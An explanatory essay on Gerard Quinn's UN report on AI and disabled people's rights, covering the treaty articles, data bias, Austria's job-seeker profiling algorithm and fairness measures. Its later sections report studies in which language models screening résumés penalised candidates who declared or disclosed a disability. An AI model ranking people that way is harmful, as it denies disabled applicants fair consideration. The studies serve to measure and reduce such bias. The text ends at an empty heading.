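# Gerard Quinn's UN report on artificial intelligence and the rights of disabled people

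## The report and the treaty it applies

*Rights of persons with disabilities*, by Gerard Quinn, is a report to the United Nations Human Rights Council on how artificial intelligence affects the rights of disabled people. Quinn, an Irish legal scholar, wrote it as UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities. The report, numbered A/HRC/49/52, is dated 28 December 2021, and he presented it to the Council in March 2022. He judges AI by the *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (CRPD), which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2006. The CRPD contains no reference to AI, so Quinn interprets the general duties that states accepted under it to work out what they require of governments that buy, use or regulate the technology.

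A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert whom the Human Rights Council appoints to examine one subject or one country. These experts are unpaid, according to *The Special Procedures of the Human Rights Council* by the human rights federation FIDH. They serve in a personal capacity for at most six years, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Special procedures*. The Council created the disability post in 2014, and Quinn was the second person to hold it, leaving on 31 October 2023. His successor, Heba Hagrass (2024), lists three tasks of the post in a report also titled *Rights of persons with disabilities*: exchanging information with governments and others about violations, writing annual reports and thematic studies, and visiting countries at their governments' invitation.

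None of those tasks includes deciding cases or making law, so the report binds no state. The CRPD does bind the states that have ratified it. *Leaving no one behind* (2025), a United Nations background note for a conference of those states, puts their number at more than 190. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, set out its reading of the equality provisions in *General comment No. 6 (2018) on equality and non-discrimination* (2018). General comments do not bind states either, but they carry more weight than a rapporteur's view, and Quinn relies on this one.

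To prepare the study, Quinn sent a questionnaire to governments, national human rights institutions, UN agencies, businesses, civil society groups and disabled people's organisations. He received 35 contributions. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) set a deadline of 3 November 2021 in its *Call for inputs*, eight weeks before the date on the finished report, and accepted answers only in English. The European Disability Forum (2021), a federation of disabled people's organisations, reproduced the questions in its reply. They covered dealings with the state, goods and services, work, education and information, and independent living. Quinn also announced there that he expected to propose "red lines" against harmful uses, as well as good practices. The federation had little to report on the benefits of AI in public services. It knew of more helpful uses by private companies and by disabled people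 themselves than by public authorities. Quinn's report draws on the submissions and published research, and includes no measurements of his own.

### How a system learns, and what profiling is

In most of the systems Quinn discusses, programmers supply a set of examples, called training data, instead of writing the rules for a decision. A learning procedure adjusts the system until its outputs fit those examples, and the system then applies the same patterns to new cases. In Quinn's example of recruitment, an employer that wants software to pick out good candidates supplies records of the age, education and work history of employees it regards as successful, and perhaps recordings of their interviews. The procedure finds which recorded features correlate with success, and the finished system scores applicants on those features. No one has to ask why the earlier recruits did well, or whether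 a person unlike them could do the job with different equipment or hours.

Profiling is the automated use of personal data to judge or predict something about a person, such as job prospects or risk of fraud. The output may trigger a decision by itself, or it may go to an official who decides. Quinn has limited trust in the official, who may accept the output uncritically. He is concerned with systems that sort and score people. He wrote almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, and his report does not discuss general-purpose chatbots.

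### Discrimination ahead of accessibility

Quinn expects AI to do a great deal of good. His examples include tools that find accessible routes through a neighbourhood, and speech-to-text software that helps make up for a chronic shortage of sign language interpreters. He also thinks AI could help find better adjustments for individual disabled people. In 2021, however, the European Disability Forum judged that automatic subtitles for presentations were not yet accurate enough for full participation. In 2025 the United Nations still described users' experience of AI products as ranging from positive to very disappointing.

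In paragraph 38, Quinn argues that the central issue is "equal treatment or discrimination". He accepts that AI also raises problems of accessibility, the usual focus of discussions of technology and disability, which concerns whether disabled people can use a product. But an accessible test may still be scored in a discriminatory way. For example, a blind applicant may be able to take an online test with a screen reader, software that reads the page aloud, but lose marks because the screen reader slows them down.

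In paragraph 73(b) Quinn traces the harm to four causes:

- Data sets are poor or leave disabled people out, which he considers "almost bound to lead to discrimination".
- The technology lacks transparency. Many systems are black boxes, whose reasons for an output nobody can see because they are secret or too complex to follow.
- Automated decisions bypass the duty of reasonable accommodation, so that nobody considers whether an adjustment would have changed the outcome.
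- People who suffer discrimination lack effective remedies.

The evidence for this in 2021 was less clear than his conclusions suggest. He calls the negative impacts "well documented" there, but earlier in the report he finds "little detailed assessment" of AI's benefits and harms for disabled people, and only a handful of formal complaints, investigations or legal actions. Both statements can be true if the documentation mainly covers how harm happens and individual cases, with little on how often it occurs. In 2025 the United Nations still reported a lack of statistics and few evidence-based studies.

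### The legal vocabulary

Article 2 of the CRPD defines discrimination as any distinction, exclusion or restriction on the basis of disability that has the "purpose or effect" of impairing the equal enjoyment of rights, in any field. A discriminatory effect is enough, and the Committee adds that the motive of the discriminating party is irrelevant. The 2006 treaty can so apply to machine learning, even though software has no motives and its developers may never have considered disabled people.

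Direct discrimination means treating a disabled person less favourably than others in a similar situation because of disability. The Committee gives the example of a state school that turns away a disabled child to avoid changing its programme. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule to everyone that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. The Committee's example is a job interview on the second floor of a building without a lift. The Committee's own definition requires only a disproportionate negative impact; the test of justification comes from equality laws such as the European Union's. Software that marked down every applicant who declared a disability would discriminate directly, and a time limit that was the same for everybody might do so indirectly.

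Reasonable accommodation is a change made for one disabled person so that they can exercise a right equally, such as a different form of test. Refusing it is itself discrimination unless the change would impose a "disproportionate or undue burden". According to the Committee, an employer or other body that claims such a burden must prove it. Earlier UN treaties on racial discrimination and discrimination against women did not include the refusal of reasonable accommodation in their definitions of discrimination.

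Inclusive equality is the Committee's reading of equality. It requires removing barriers as well as treating people alike. Treating similar people similarly addresses open prejudice, but it does nothing for someone whose situation differs. The Committee therefore adds four dimensions: redistribution to address economic disadvantage, recognition of dignity against stigma and stereotype, participation in society, and accommodation of difference. Quinn attributes inclusive equality to article 5 itself. The phrase does not appear in that article, but the article does require states to prohibit all disability discrimination and take appropriate steps to ensure accommodation.

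### What the articles require and what Quinn infers

Quinn's boldest inference from articles 2 and 5 is that the duty of accommodation "may have an anticipatory dimension". On this view, a company that can foresee its interview software causing trouble for some disabled applicants should plan adjustments before any such applicant appears. But article 2 refers to changes "where needed in a particular case", and the Committee calls accommodation an "individualized reactive duty". The Committee places the duty to plan ahead under accessibility, in article 9. It does extend accommodation to cases where the responsible body should have realised that a person had a disability and might need an adjustment, but the duty still depends on there being a particular person to accommodate.

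The classification affects how soon employers must act. Accessibility duties relate to groups, and states may implement them gradually, whereas accommodation applies at once and refusing it is discrimination. If planning ahead counts only as accessibility, an employer with unsuitable software has more time. The practical case for Quinn's view is strong, because an applicant whom software rejects before any human has looked at the application has no chance to ask for accommodation. But his view goes further than the Committee's text, so he is right to say only "may".

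Quinn uses article 4(1)(e) to extend his argument from governments to companies. He presents it as an obligation on states to end disability discrimination by "any person, organization or private enterprise". The full clause in the CRPD obliges them to "take all appropriate measures" to that end. This is a duty to act, but it leaves states some choice of means and does not make them answerable for every biased product. Quinn's conclusion that governments must regulate private developers and users of AI still holds, and the Committee likewise holds that the ban on discrimination extends to the private sector. He finds a further hint in article 9(2)(h), on promoting technology "at an early stage", but that clause concerns accessible technology and so is less relevant to biased decisions. Article 4(1)(d) applies more directly to systems that the state itself buys or runs, since it requires public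 authorities to act in conformity with the treaty.

Article 4(3) requires states to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people, through their representative organisations, when making law and policy to implement the treaty and in other decisions on disability issues. Quinn says that the treaty requires such engagement in the development, procurement and deployment of AI systems. This follows closely from the text when a government is drafting an AI law or buying software to assess benefit claims. But article 4(3) is addressed to states, so a private firm designing a product would have a legal duty to consult only if national legislation imposed one. Consultation by firms may still be good practice, and Quinn adds that it makes business sense.

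Quinn is most specific about recruitment. Article 27 requires states to prohibit disability discrimination in all matters of employment, including recruitment and hiring, and to ensure accommodation in the workplace. Article 9 requires them to remove barriers in workplaces and in information technology. From these two articles, Quinn infers that employers must use AI tools in ways that avoid the discriminatory impact of inaccessible technology. He says applicants who need an alternative test should have one, and its results should count equally. He also suggests a parallel hiring track without algorithms for a certain percentage of all candidates, so that using it carries no stigma. The alternative test is an ordinary accommodation, but the parallel track is a policy proposal, and article 27 does not oblige employers to offer it.

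Article 12 guarantees legal capacity, a person's standing to hold rights and make legally valid decisions, on an equal basis with others. Quinn argues that profiling people without their knowledge raises issues under both this article and the principle of autonomy in article 3. This is a loose reading of article 12, since its drafters were concerned with matters such as guardianship and support in making decisions. He passes over article 12(5), which would have served him better. It requires equal access to "bank loans, mortgages and other forms of financial credit", which bears directly on automated credit scoring, one of his examples.

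Article 22 obliges states to protect the privacy of disabled people's personal, health and rehabilitation information. Article 31 requires states to collect statistics for policy, subject to confidentiality and data protection law. Quinn derives from these two articles a right to access, share, understand, control and delete one's data, including anything an algorithm has inferred about a person. Neither article mentions deletion or inferred data, which Quinn added. A 2025 United Nations note repeated most of this list but left out deletion. Its treatment of articles 4, 25 and 31 is also close to Quinn's, but it cites his report, so it is weak evidence that others reached the same reading independently.

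The treaty applies most directly to AI in health. Article 25 requires states to prohibit discrimination in health insurance, and in life insurance where national law permits it, and to prevent discriminatory denial of care. It covers an insurer that refuses disabled customers because of a model's output just as it covers one that uses a printed table, so Quinn needs no new legal doctrine here. There is still some disagreement about what the article's "fair and reasonable" standard for insurance allows when the risks really do differ. Article 28 guarantees social protection without discrimination, including help with disability-related expenses for families in poverty. Quinn worries that automated decisions on these benefits may escape scrutiny. The article has no rule on transparency, so this part of his argument depends on showing that secrecy conceals or causes unequal treatment.

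Quinn invokes other articles more briefly. One of them, article 30(3) on intellectual property, supports his case against commercial secrecy; the rest appear below.

| CRPD article | What states must do | What Quinn infers for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 7: children | Put disabled children's best interests first and hear their views | Involve them in designing products meant for them |
| 11: emergencies and armed conflict | Protect disabled people in situations of risk | Autonomous weapons and checkpoint software may mistake disabled people for threats |
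| 18: nationality and movement | Not deprive anyone of identity documents because of disability | Biometric identification needs accessible design and a fallback |
| 21: expression and information | Provide public information in accessible formats | AI can help with formats, but also with censorship and monitoring |
| 23: home and family | End discrimination in marriage and parenthood | AI-assisted genetic and reproductive screening needs safeguards |
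| 24: education | Provide inclusive education | AI must not reinforce or justify segregation |
| 26: rehabilitation | Provide rehabilitation services | Disabled people must share equally in the benefits of new tools |
| 29: political life | Guarantee voting and other political rights | Voting tools must be accessible, and surveillance must not deter participation |
| 32: international cooperation | Share research and assistive technology | Development programmes should promote inclusive AI |

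### The Council's debate and Quinn's later remarks

Quinn presented the report on 14 March 2022 in an "interactive dialogue", a session in which states and organisations respond in short statements and do not vote. UN Geneva's press summary, *Human Rights Council Discusses Artificial Intelligence*, records a broad welcome and no challenge to his reading of the treaty, though the format made this only a mild test. Ireland (2022) took up the first of his four causes, unrepresentative data, and asked how national human rights institutions could be involved. Australia, in its *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur* (2022), pointed to disabled people who already used AI for communication and reading with support from its national disability insurance scheme. It recommended strong anti-discrimination and privacy laws, and asked how states could help companies draw on disabled people's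 expertise.

One speaker, unnamed in the summary, objected that the subject was far removed from the lives of millions without food or water, "let alone digital technology". This objection about priorities has force against the hopeful half of Quinn's thesis, since people who cannot afford a device or a connection gain nothing from a captioning app. It is weaker against the other half, because a government can score a person's benefit claim or demand a fingerprint even if that person has no device. Quinn's report mentions national identification projects in West Africa that were already using biometric technology. His reply in the debate was hopeful. He said that AI could help poorer countries leapfrog obstacles to development, then asked for inclusive design from the start, for software that finds accommodations instead of bypassing them, and for a new balance between intellectual property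 and the CRPD.

He returned to the subject on 13 June 2023, in a video address to the states that have ratified the treaty. In his *Statement by Mr. Gerard Quinn* (2023) he called AI "probably the issue of our times". Accommodation had been one of four causes in the report, but he now gave it the most weight, calling it "the jewel in the crown of international disability law". He argued that if machines can make decisions about people while avoiding the duty to accommodate them, they neutralise the advances that disabled people have won in equality law. He distinguished this concern from two more familiar causes, privacy and wider access to existing technology, though he did not dismiss either. He recalled that disabled people had lost out when the internet arrived in the 1990s and had been catching up ever since through "ad hoc web accessibility laws". He wanted them included in the debate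 over AI before the same thing happened again.

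## How training data and profiling disadvantage disabled people

In paragraph 61 of his report, Quinn explains how AI comes to discriminate, mostly through examples. His first is an image search for "athlete", which he thinks is unlikely to return pictures of disabled athletes. He cites no study for this. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (Guo, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), a position paper he uses elsewhere, describes such an omission as likely, but the documented cases it cites concern gender. Several of Quinn's other examples also describe a plausible mechanism but have little evidence behind them.

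### Past hiring decisions

According to Quinn, recruitment software that learns from an employer's past hires forms a model of a "standard" good employee and compares applicants against it. A firm that has hired almost no disabled people has almost no records of a disabled person doing the job well, so the software gives no credit for features common among disabled applicants. The problem is worse if the records include applicants rejected by prejudiced recruiters, because training treats each rejection as correct and adjusts the software to repeat it.

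An algorithm can disadvantage disabled people even if its data has no field marked "disability". *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (Binns and Kirkham, 2021) points out that an algorithm can pick up features that correlate with a disability. Suppose most of a firm's successful recruits once held a summer internship. An applicant who spent their summers in medical treatment has no internship to list, so the software lowers their score without any information about their health. Quinn gives missing internships as an example, and adds that a human almost never reads an applicant's explanation of equivalent experience.

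Quinn writes that relying on previous employees "necessarily" creates a biased data set, but he then makes an exception for companies whose hiring was already inclusive. Even those companies' records can be misleading. For example, if a deaf employee received poor appraisals because nobody captioned the meetings, those appraisals don't show how well a deaf applicant would do with captions.

### Rare cases and average accuracy

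Some disabled people are missing from the training data, and others appear so rarely that training does little to make the system accurate for them. Quinn writes of faces that do not conform to a "standard" and of "atypical attributes". Researchers call a case unlike most of the training data an "outlier", and Guo and colleagues warn that AI techniques may overlook disabled people as outliers even when the data include them.

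The reason is largely arithmetical. Training normally reduces a model's total error across all the examples, and developers often judge the model by its overall accuracy. Suppose a developer tests a model on 980 typical people and 20 atypical people, and it is right about 931 of the typical people (95%) and 5 of the atypical people (25%). Its overall accuracy is 93.6%, which looks respectable. Getting all 20 atypical people right would raise that figure only to 95.1%. Correcting 16 errors among the typical people instead would raise it slightly more, to 95.2%, and the model would still be wrong about 15 of the 20 atypical people.

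Facial analysis is Quinn's main example. Automated interview software measures features such as facial expression, eye contact and vocal enthusiasm in a video recording, compares them with patterns from its training data, and scores the applicant on traits such as emotional stability. An applicant whose face moves differently after a stroke may score badly, and the employer may reject them before anyone has met them. Binns and Kirkham report that HireVue, which sells interview software, once claimed that facial actions could account for 29% of a person's employability score. The company dropped facial analysis after an outside audit, before Quinn's report came out.

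Quinn overstates what researchers had found about these failures. In paragraph 65, he writes "Evidence shows" before saying that facial analysis may not work well for people with Down's syndrome, achondroplasia (a form of dwarfism), or a cleft lip or palate. His source is Guo and colleagues, who use nearly the same words but introduce them with "We hypothesize". They listed where they expected problems and called for tests, but did not measure any failures of facial analysis themselves. Quinn attributes the warning about blind people to "studies", but it comes from the same passage of their paper. He also refers to "documentary evidence" that some algorithms judged disabled people untrustworthy because of their faces, but gives no separate source for it.

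The prediction was still reasonable, because Guo and colleagues could point to known failures in related technologies. Image recognition often makes more errors on photographs that blind people take, which may be blurred or badly framed, and speech recognition has trouble with the accents of some deaf speakers.

### Misleading proxies

A system can also measure a person accurately but draw the wrong conclusion when it relies on a proxy, a recorded feature that stands in for something not recorded. In paragraph 64 Quinn gives the example of capital letters in loan applications. Lenders have found, using models, that applicants who capitalise words correctly tend to be more creditworthy, so a model may lower the credit score of someone who does not.

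Quinn says that judging loan applicants by their use of capital letters might be unfair to disabled people. He doesn't name a disability, but his source, Binns and Kirkham, names dyslexia. A dyslexic person may misplace capital letters but be just as able to repay the loan as anyone else.

A hypothetical example shows how a real correlation can mislead. Suppose that 1,000 borrowers make mistakes with capital letters. Of these, 900 are not dyslexic, and 10% of them default. The other 100 are dyslexic, and only 4% default, the same rate as among borrowers who make no mistakes. In total 94 default, so a model with no other information puts everyone's risk at 9.4%, more than twice the true figure for the dyslexic borrowers. The lender has little reason to notice the error, because the estimate is right for the 1,000 as a whole.

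Binns and Kirkham credit the correlation to a 2020 study by Berg and colleagues. The harm to dyslexic borrowers is their own inference. They write that it "might" occur and cite no measurement of dyslexic people's credit scores. Quinn represents them fairly by keeping the "might", but the example supports a hypothesis about disability and does not show how often the harm occurs.

Proxies can also reveal a disability that someone has not disclosed. Quinn mentions reports that emotion recognition software can expose students' learning disabilities.

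### A negative weight for disability

Profiling systems can also include disability as an explicit input with its own weight. Quinn writes in paragraph 33 that one employability tool gave disabled candidates a "negative weighting" and that the employment agency gave them less support as a result. His footnote attributes the tool to Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS), which announced it in October 2018 and began a pilot soon afterwards. Its inputs included age, gender, education, health impairment, care responsibilities, work history and region, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. The system used these to estimate each job seeker's chance of finding work and assign them to one of three groups, which *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) describes as follows.

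| Group | Predicted chance of work | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A, high | More than 66% for at least 3 months' work within 7 months | Less, since they would probably find work anyway |
| B, medium | Everyone not in A or C | The main target of spending |
| C, low | Less than 25% for at least 6 months' work within 2 years | Less, with supervision by an outside body |

The agency published a simplified version of the model as a logistic regression. In this method each characteristic adds a fixed amount, its coefficient, to a score, and the score is the logarithm of the odds of success:

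log(p / (1 − p)) = intercept + sum of the coefficients that apply

Here p is the predicted chance of finding work, and the odds are that chance divided by the chance of not finding work. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, give the coefficients for job seekers under 25. The one for health impairment, a category that only partly overlaps with disability, is −0.82. Since e^−0.82 is about 0.44, an impairment lowers the predicted odds by about 56%. (A note to their table describes the coefficients as base-10 logarithms, which would make the reduction 85%. Natural logarithms are standard in logistic regression and fit the values better: on the base-10 reading, vocational schooling alone would multiply the odds by more than twelve.)

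A man aged 20 to 24 with vocational schooling, and every other characteristic at its base value, scores −0.30 + 0.29 + 1.10 = 1.09. This corresponds to a chance of about 75% and puts him in group A. A health impairment lowers his score to 0.27 and his chance to about 57%, which moves him into group B, where he would receive more support. A negative weight can therefore help a disabled person, although Quinn describes only the harmful case. It does harm when it moves someone from B to C, and the agency did not use group C for people this young.

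The agency defended the weights as reflecting the "harsh reality" of the labour market. It also said that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for the job prospects of people in groups A and C, so the money was better spent on group B. But the system estimated only people's chance of finding work, not how much help would improve it. Achterhold and colleagues add that the agency built the model on data from people who had already received support at caseworkers' discretion, so the model cannot show how anyone would have fared without support. A single weight for health impairment also averages over people who had suitable adjustments at work and people who did not.

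People in group C probably lost less support than Quinn's wording suggests. According to PPC Land, they kept access to 90–95% of support measures but lost expensive specialised training, which could have mattered most to some of them.

Achterhold and colleagues tested the published model on 678 job seekers under 25 in Vienna, using survey and employment records from people who registered in 2014. They held back 30% of the cases for the evaluation. The model classified 67% of these correctly, hardly better than predicting that everyone would fail to find work in time, since about two-thirds of the young people did fail. Of those it placed in group A, only half found work in time, whereas the agency had reported 73% in its documentation.

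The reanalysis measured fairness between women and men. Among people who did not find work, the model was more likely to place women in group A by mistake, and so to deny them support. The reanalysis did not compare disabled and non-disabled job seekers, so it casts doubt on the model's accuracy without showing discrimination against disabled people. Achterhold and colleagues cite better evidence from Belgium, a 2021 study by Desiere and Struyven of the Flemish employment service's profiling tool. The tool wrongly classed disabled job seekers as at high risk of long-term unemployment more often than non-disabled ones. This gap was wider than under a simple rule-based method, although the tool was more accurate overall.

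The Austrian system never went into national use. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, advisers would have had to use it from 1 January 2021, but the data protection authority banned it in August 2020. The agency won its first appeal, but the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling in December 2023. The agency won again in the Federal Administrative Court on 1 September 2025. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the judges found no breach of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation because advisers made the final decision and could override the score. The data protection authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal.

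The judges saw no sign that advisers would treat the score as decisive, so they did not share Quinn's worry about officials who accept an output uncritically. But they ruled under data protection law and did not settle whether the weight for health impairment was compatible with equality law. Eurofound says the decision supports the tool's continued use, but according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the agency had to delete the system and its data in 2020, and its head, Johannes Kopf, has ruled out reviving it. Kopf added that anyone starting now would probably use AI instead of regression.

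### Language models as recruiters

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) provides a kind of measurement that Quinn did not have. The researchers tested 29 language models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates and made eight versions of each résumé that differed only in the stated gender, race and disability status. Each model read 70,800 pairs of résumés from different candidates and chose one candidate from each pair. Because the researchers knew every candidate's qualifications, they could separate the effect of the disability statement from the effects of education, skills and experience.

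Of the 29 models, 20 had undergone post-training, in which developers use curated examples to make a model follow instructions and human norms. These models chose disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates. They favoured women by 13% and Black candidates by 8%. The disability result varied, and some models favoured disabled candidates. The test measured only the effect of declaring a disability. The résumés contained no gaps due to illness and the models received no images of faces, so the harms from unusual careers, outliers and proxies would be additional.

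Wang and colleagues compared ten matched pairs of models before and after post-training to isolate its effect. The disability penalty grew by 152%, from roughly 3% to 8%. But the contents of the résumés had little effect on the models' output before post-training, and the weight on qualifications grew more than the penalty did, by 235–352%. The penalty therefore shrank relative to education. On the study's coefficients, before post-training a disability hurt a candidate as much as having 1.6 fewer years of education, and afterwards as much as having 0.9 fewer. The advantage for women and Black candidates, by contrast, grew faster than the weight on qualifications.

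Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the post-training data. Olmo-3 is the only model family in their sample with fully open training data, and they examined the safety portion of its post-training dataset, about 110,000 of 2.15 million examples. Disability appeared in 4.6% of these safety examples, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap was wider in examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

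This is consistent with how the models behave but does not prove the cause. The matched pairs show that post-training changed the penalty, but not which feature of post-training was responsible. A direct test would be to retrain a model on data that includes more about disability and see whether the penalty fell. The main paper reports no such test. The safety examples are also only about 5% of the dataset, and disability could be more or less common in the rest.

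Wang and colleagues compare their results with a review of 169 experiments in which researchers sent employers matched applications. Human employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses. A separate field experiment found 26% fewer, still more than four times the models' penalty. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the employers were deciding whether to answer an application and the models had to pick one of two candidates. Even so, an employer that replaced a typical human screener with one of these models might discriminate less against people who declare a disability. This complicates Quinn's account, which mentions freedom from human bias only as a theoretical promise of AI.

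Wang and colleagues warn that even a small penalty could harm many applicants if many employers used the same model. Human discrimination is concentrated among a minority of employers, they note, while the patterns they found recur across vendors. Their concern applies less to disability, because some models favoured disabled candidates and others penalised them, so an applicant's chances would depend on which model the employer had chosen.

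## What fairness measures can and cannot do for disability

When a system discriminates because its training data leave out disabled people, AI developers commonly see adding data about them as the remedy, Quinn writes in paragraph 69 of his report. Although he recognises that disability is too fluid and varied to record as a simple yes or no, he calls a fully representative dataset "challenging, but not impossible" and wants developers to consult disabled people from the start. Shari Trewin, an accessibility researcher at IBM, had been more doubtful in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018), where she argued that disability takes too many forms and degrees for balanced data to be an easy remedy.

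### How far more data can help

Balancing the data has worked for other groups. After researchers found that face-analysis systems made far more errors on Black women than on white men, IBM rebalanced its training data and cut the disparity in its own system by an order of magnitude. IBM needed more examples of only a few groups, but disability takes many more forms. If a developer recorded just ten kinds of impairment, each as absent, mild or severe, there would be 59,049 possible combinations, and most would have few or no people in any dataset. Trewin adds that impairments change over time, and that more varied data can make some models less accurate overall. Developers may then need separate models for groups such as deaf speakers.

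Trewin still calls representative data "an essential step", so she and Quinn agree that developers should collect it. They differ over how much it can achieve, and Quinn does not say how to tell when a dataset is fully representative.

Speech recognition offers some evidence for both of them. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest using about 415 hours of recordings from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, motor neurone disease (ALS), Down's syndrome, cerebral palsy or a stroke. The organisers tested each system on speakers who were not in its training data. OpenAI's Whisper, with no extra training, had a word error rate (roughly the share of words it gets wrong) of 17.82%. The winning team reached 8.11%, but it started from a different model. A team that started from the same version of Whisper reached 10.51%.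 That result is a fairer measure of what the new data added, although this team also used other techniques to reduce errors.

Quinn can point out that the recordings helped people whose speech was not in the training data. But people with Parkinson's supplied 73.4% of the training speech, and the test included too few speakers with Down's syndrome, cerebral palsy or a stroke to give separate results for those groups. Even among speakers with Parkinson's, the winning system's error rate averaged 9.61%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Since error rates can't fall below zero, such a wide spread means the system still failed some speakers badly. This fits Trewin's warning that there will always be outliers.

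### Trewin's shortlist

Speech recognition should work well for everyone, but a hiring system has to reject most applicants. To compare ways of judging whether such a system is fair, Trewin imagines 1,000 applicants for a job, 50 of them disabled. All take an online test, and an AI system uses their results, résumés and application letters to choose 20 people for interview. Five of the disabled applicants use a screen reader or magnifier. The test is not fully accessible, so they answer slowly, and the system treats slowness as a sign of low skill.

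The employer could leave disability out of the data, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness". This fits US law, which forbids employers from asking applicants about disabilities. But the system would still have the response times, so it would still reject the five applicants.

Unawareness works better against a system that reacts to the disclosure itself. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) gave five language models sets of three candidates who differed only in their answer to a question about disability ("yes", "no" or "I do not want to answer"). All five models chose the candidate who answered "no" most often. Declining to answer gave little protection, and GPT-4o-mini chose candidates who declined even less often than those who disclosed a disability. A forced choice between otherwise identical candidates can turn a slight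 preference into a large gap, so the experiment does not show how many real applicants would lose a job this way. An employer could prevent this particular harm by withholding the answers from the model.

Statistical parity requires the system to select people from each group at about the same rate. With 20 places for 1,000 applicants, the rate is 2%, or one of the 50 disabled applicants and 19 of the other 950. The employer can meet that target by choosing one of the 45 disabled applicants whom the test did not slow down, such as someone with diabetes, while the five whom it did slow down still have no chance. Checking those five as a separate group would hardly help, because 2% of five people is a tenth of a place. Even a shortlist drawn by lot would leave out all five about 90% of the time, so their absence would not look unusual. Trewin also notes that parity does not guarantee the selection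 of the best-qualified people, and that an employer can check for it only by knowing who is disabled.

Individual fairness requires similar outcomes for people who are similar for the task. In the version that Trewin takes from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, the designer defines a distance between any two applicants and limits how differently the system may treat them:

|P(a) − P(b)| ≤ d(a, b)

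Here P is an applicant's chance of selection and d is the distance between applicants a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose both answer 45 of 50 questions correctly, but a takes 30 minutes and b, who uses a screen reader, takes 55. If only correct answers count, the distance is 0 and they must have the same chance. If time counts too, the distance might be 0.8, and a's chance could be 80% and b's zero without breaking the rule. The formula does not determine whether time should count. That depends on whether the job requires speed, and whether the test measures the applicant's speed or the screen reader's. Even the number of correct answers may be misleading if the screen reader cannot read a chart in one of the questions.

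This approach has one practical advantage for disabled people: an auditor can compare similar applicants, real or invented, without knowing who is disabled. The simplest check compares two versions of the same person's résumé, and some résumé software fails it. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, created 102 fictional candidates and rewrote their résumés to be wordier, more polished, differently organised or garbled by file conversion, without changing their qualifications. Across six small open models, the rewriting changed between 28.5% and 45.6% of the comparisons between candidates. The study did not examine disability, and larger commercial systems may be less sensitive to such changes. But a dyslexic applicant, or one who dictates a résumé, could lose out because of the same weakness.

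### Using disability data to repair a system

Binns and Kirkham compare two technical fixes, which differ in when the system uses disability data. Their example is software that scores video interviews and may treat the effects of a speech impairment as signs of a weak candidate.

One fix uses disability data only during development. The developer compares scores for people with and without speech impairments, then either removes features that correlate with impairment, such as long pauses, or adds a training constraint to close the gap. The finished system does not need data on who has an impairment. But if pauses are useful for assessing other applicants, removing them makes the system less accurate for everyone.

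The other repair also uses disability data when the system makes decisions. The software could then disregard pauses only for people with speech impairments, adjust their scores, or assess these applicants with a model designed for their speech. This usually allows a better balance between accuracy and parity and preserves the ranking of applicants within each group. It works only if the employer knows which applicants have an impairment, and many of those applicants have good reason to keep that private.

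Developers often avoid this second repair because they fear that treating people differently because of a protected characteristic is direct discrimination. UK law largely removes that objection for disability, since under the Equality Act 2010 treating disabled people more favourably is not direct discrimination against non-disabled people. By contrast, favouring women is normally as unlawful as favouring men. Binns and Kirkham expect that more favourable treatment of disabled people by an AI system would sometimes be obligatory. The permission covers only favourable treatment, so an employer whose system used the same data to mark disabled applicants down could not rely on it.

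Data protection law is a greater obstacle. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, disability counts as "special category" data, which organisations may use only on specified grounds. As Binns and Kirkham read UK law in 2021, several grounds allowed an organisation to collect such data to test and correct a system, but far fewer allowed using it in fully automated decisions with serious consequences for someone. Those decisions required either the person's explicit consent or one of a list of "substantial public interest" grounds. Consent is rarely valid in recruitment, because an applicant may not feel free to refuse. Equality of opportunity, the public interest ground that looks most suitable, excluded decisions about particular individuals.

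An employer that ignores disability therefore risks indirect discrimination, but one that takes it into account could break data protection law. Having a person make the final decision would avoid the strictest data protection rules. Binns and Kirkham think the conflict may sometimes be useful if it keeps a harmful system out of use, though they would regret losing carefully adjusted systems that disabled people might welcome.

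### Changing a model's instructions

An employer that rents a language model usually cannot choose its training data, but it can change the model's instructions. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this approach on models that interpret images, scoring their answers for several kinds of bias before and after adding a prompt meant to reduce it. The score for harmful interpretation fell from about 37 to 5 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from about 39 to 4 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Stereotyping scores fell to nearly zero in almost all the models, though these two had started below 2. The models did not achieve this by refusing to answer more often. GPT-4o-mini and one other model became worse on some measures, such as the regard they showed for the person.

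*AccessEval* (2025), a test of disability bias in language models, reports that disability-aware prompts also improved results in a preliminary trial. Larger models were not consistently less biased, so employers cannot rely on the next model to remove the problem. Both tests measured the text that models produce. A model could describe disabled people respectfully and still rank them lower, so an employer would also need to test the model's selections.

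### What accommodation adds

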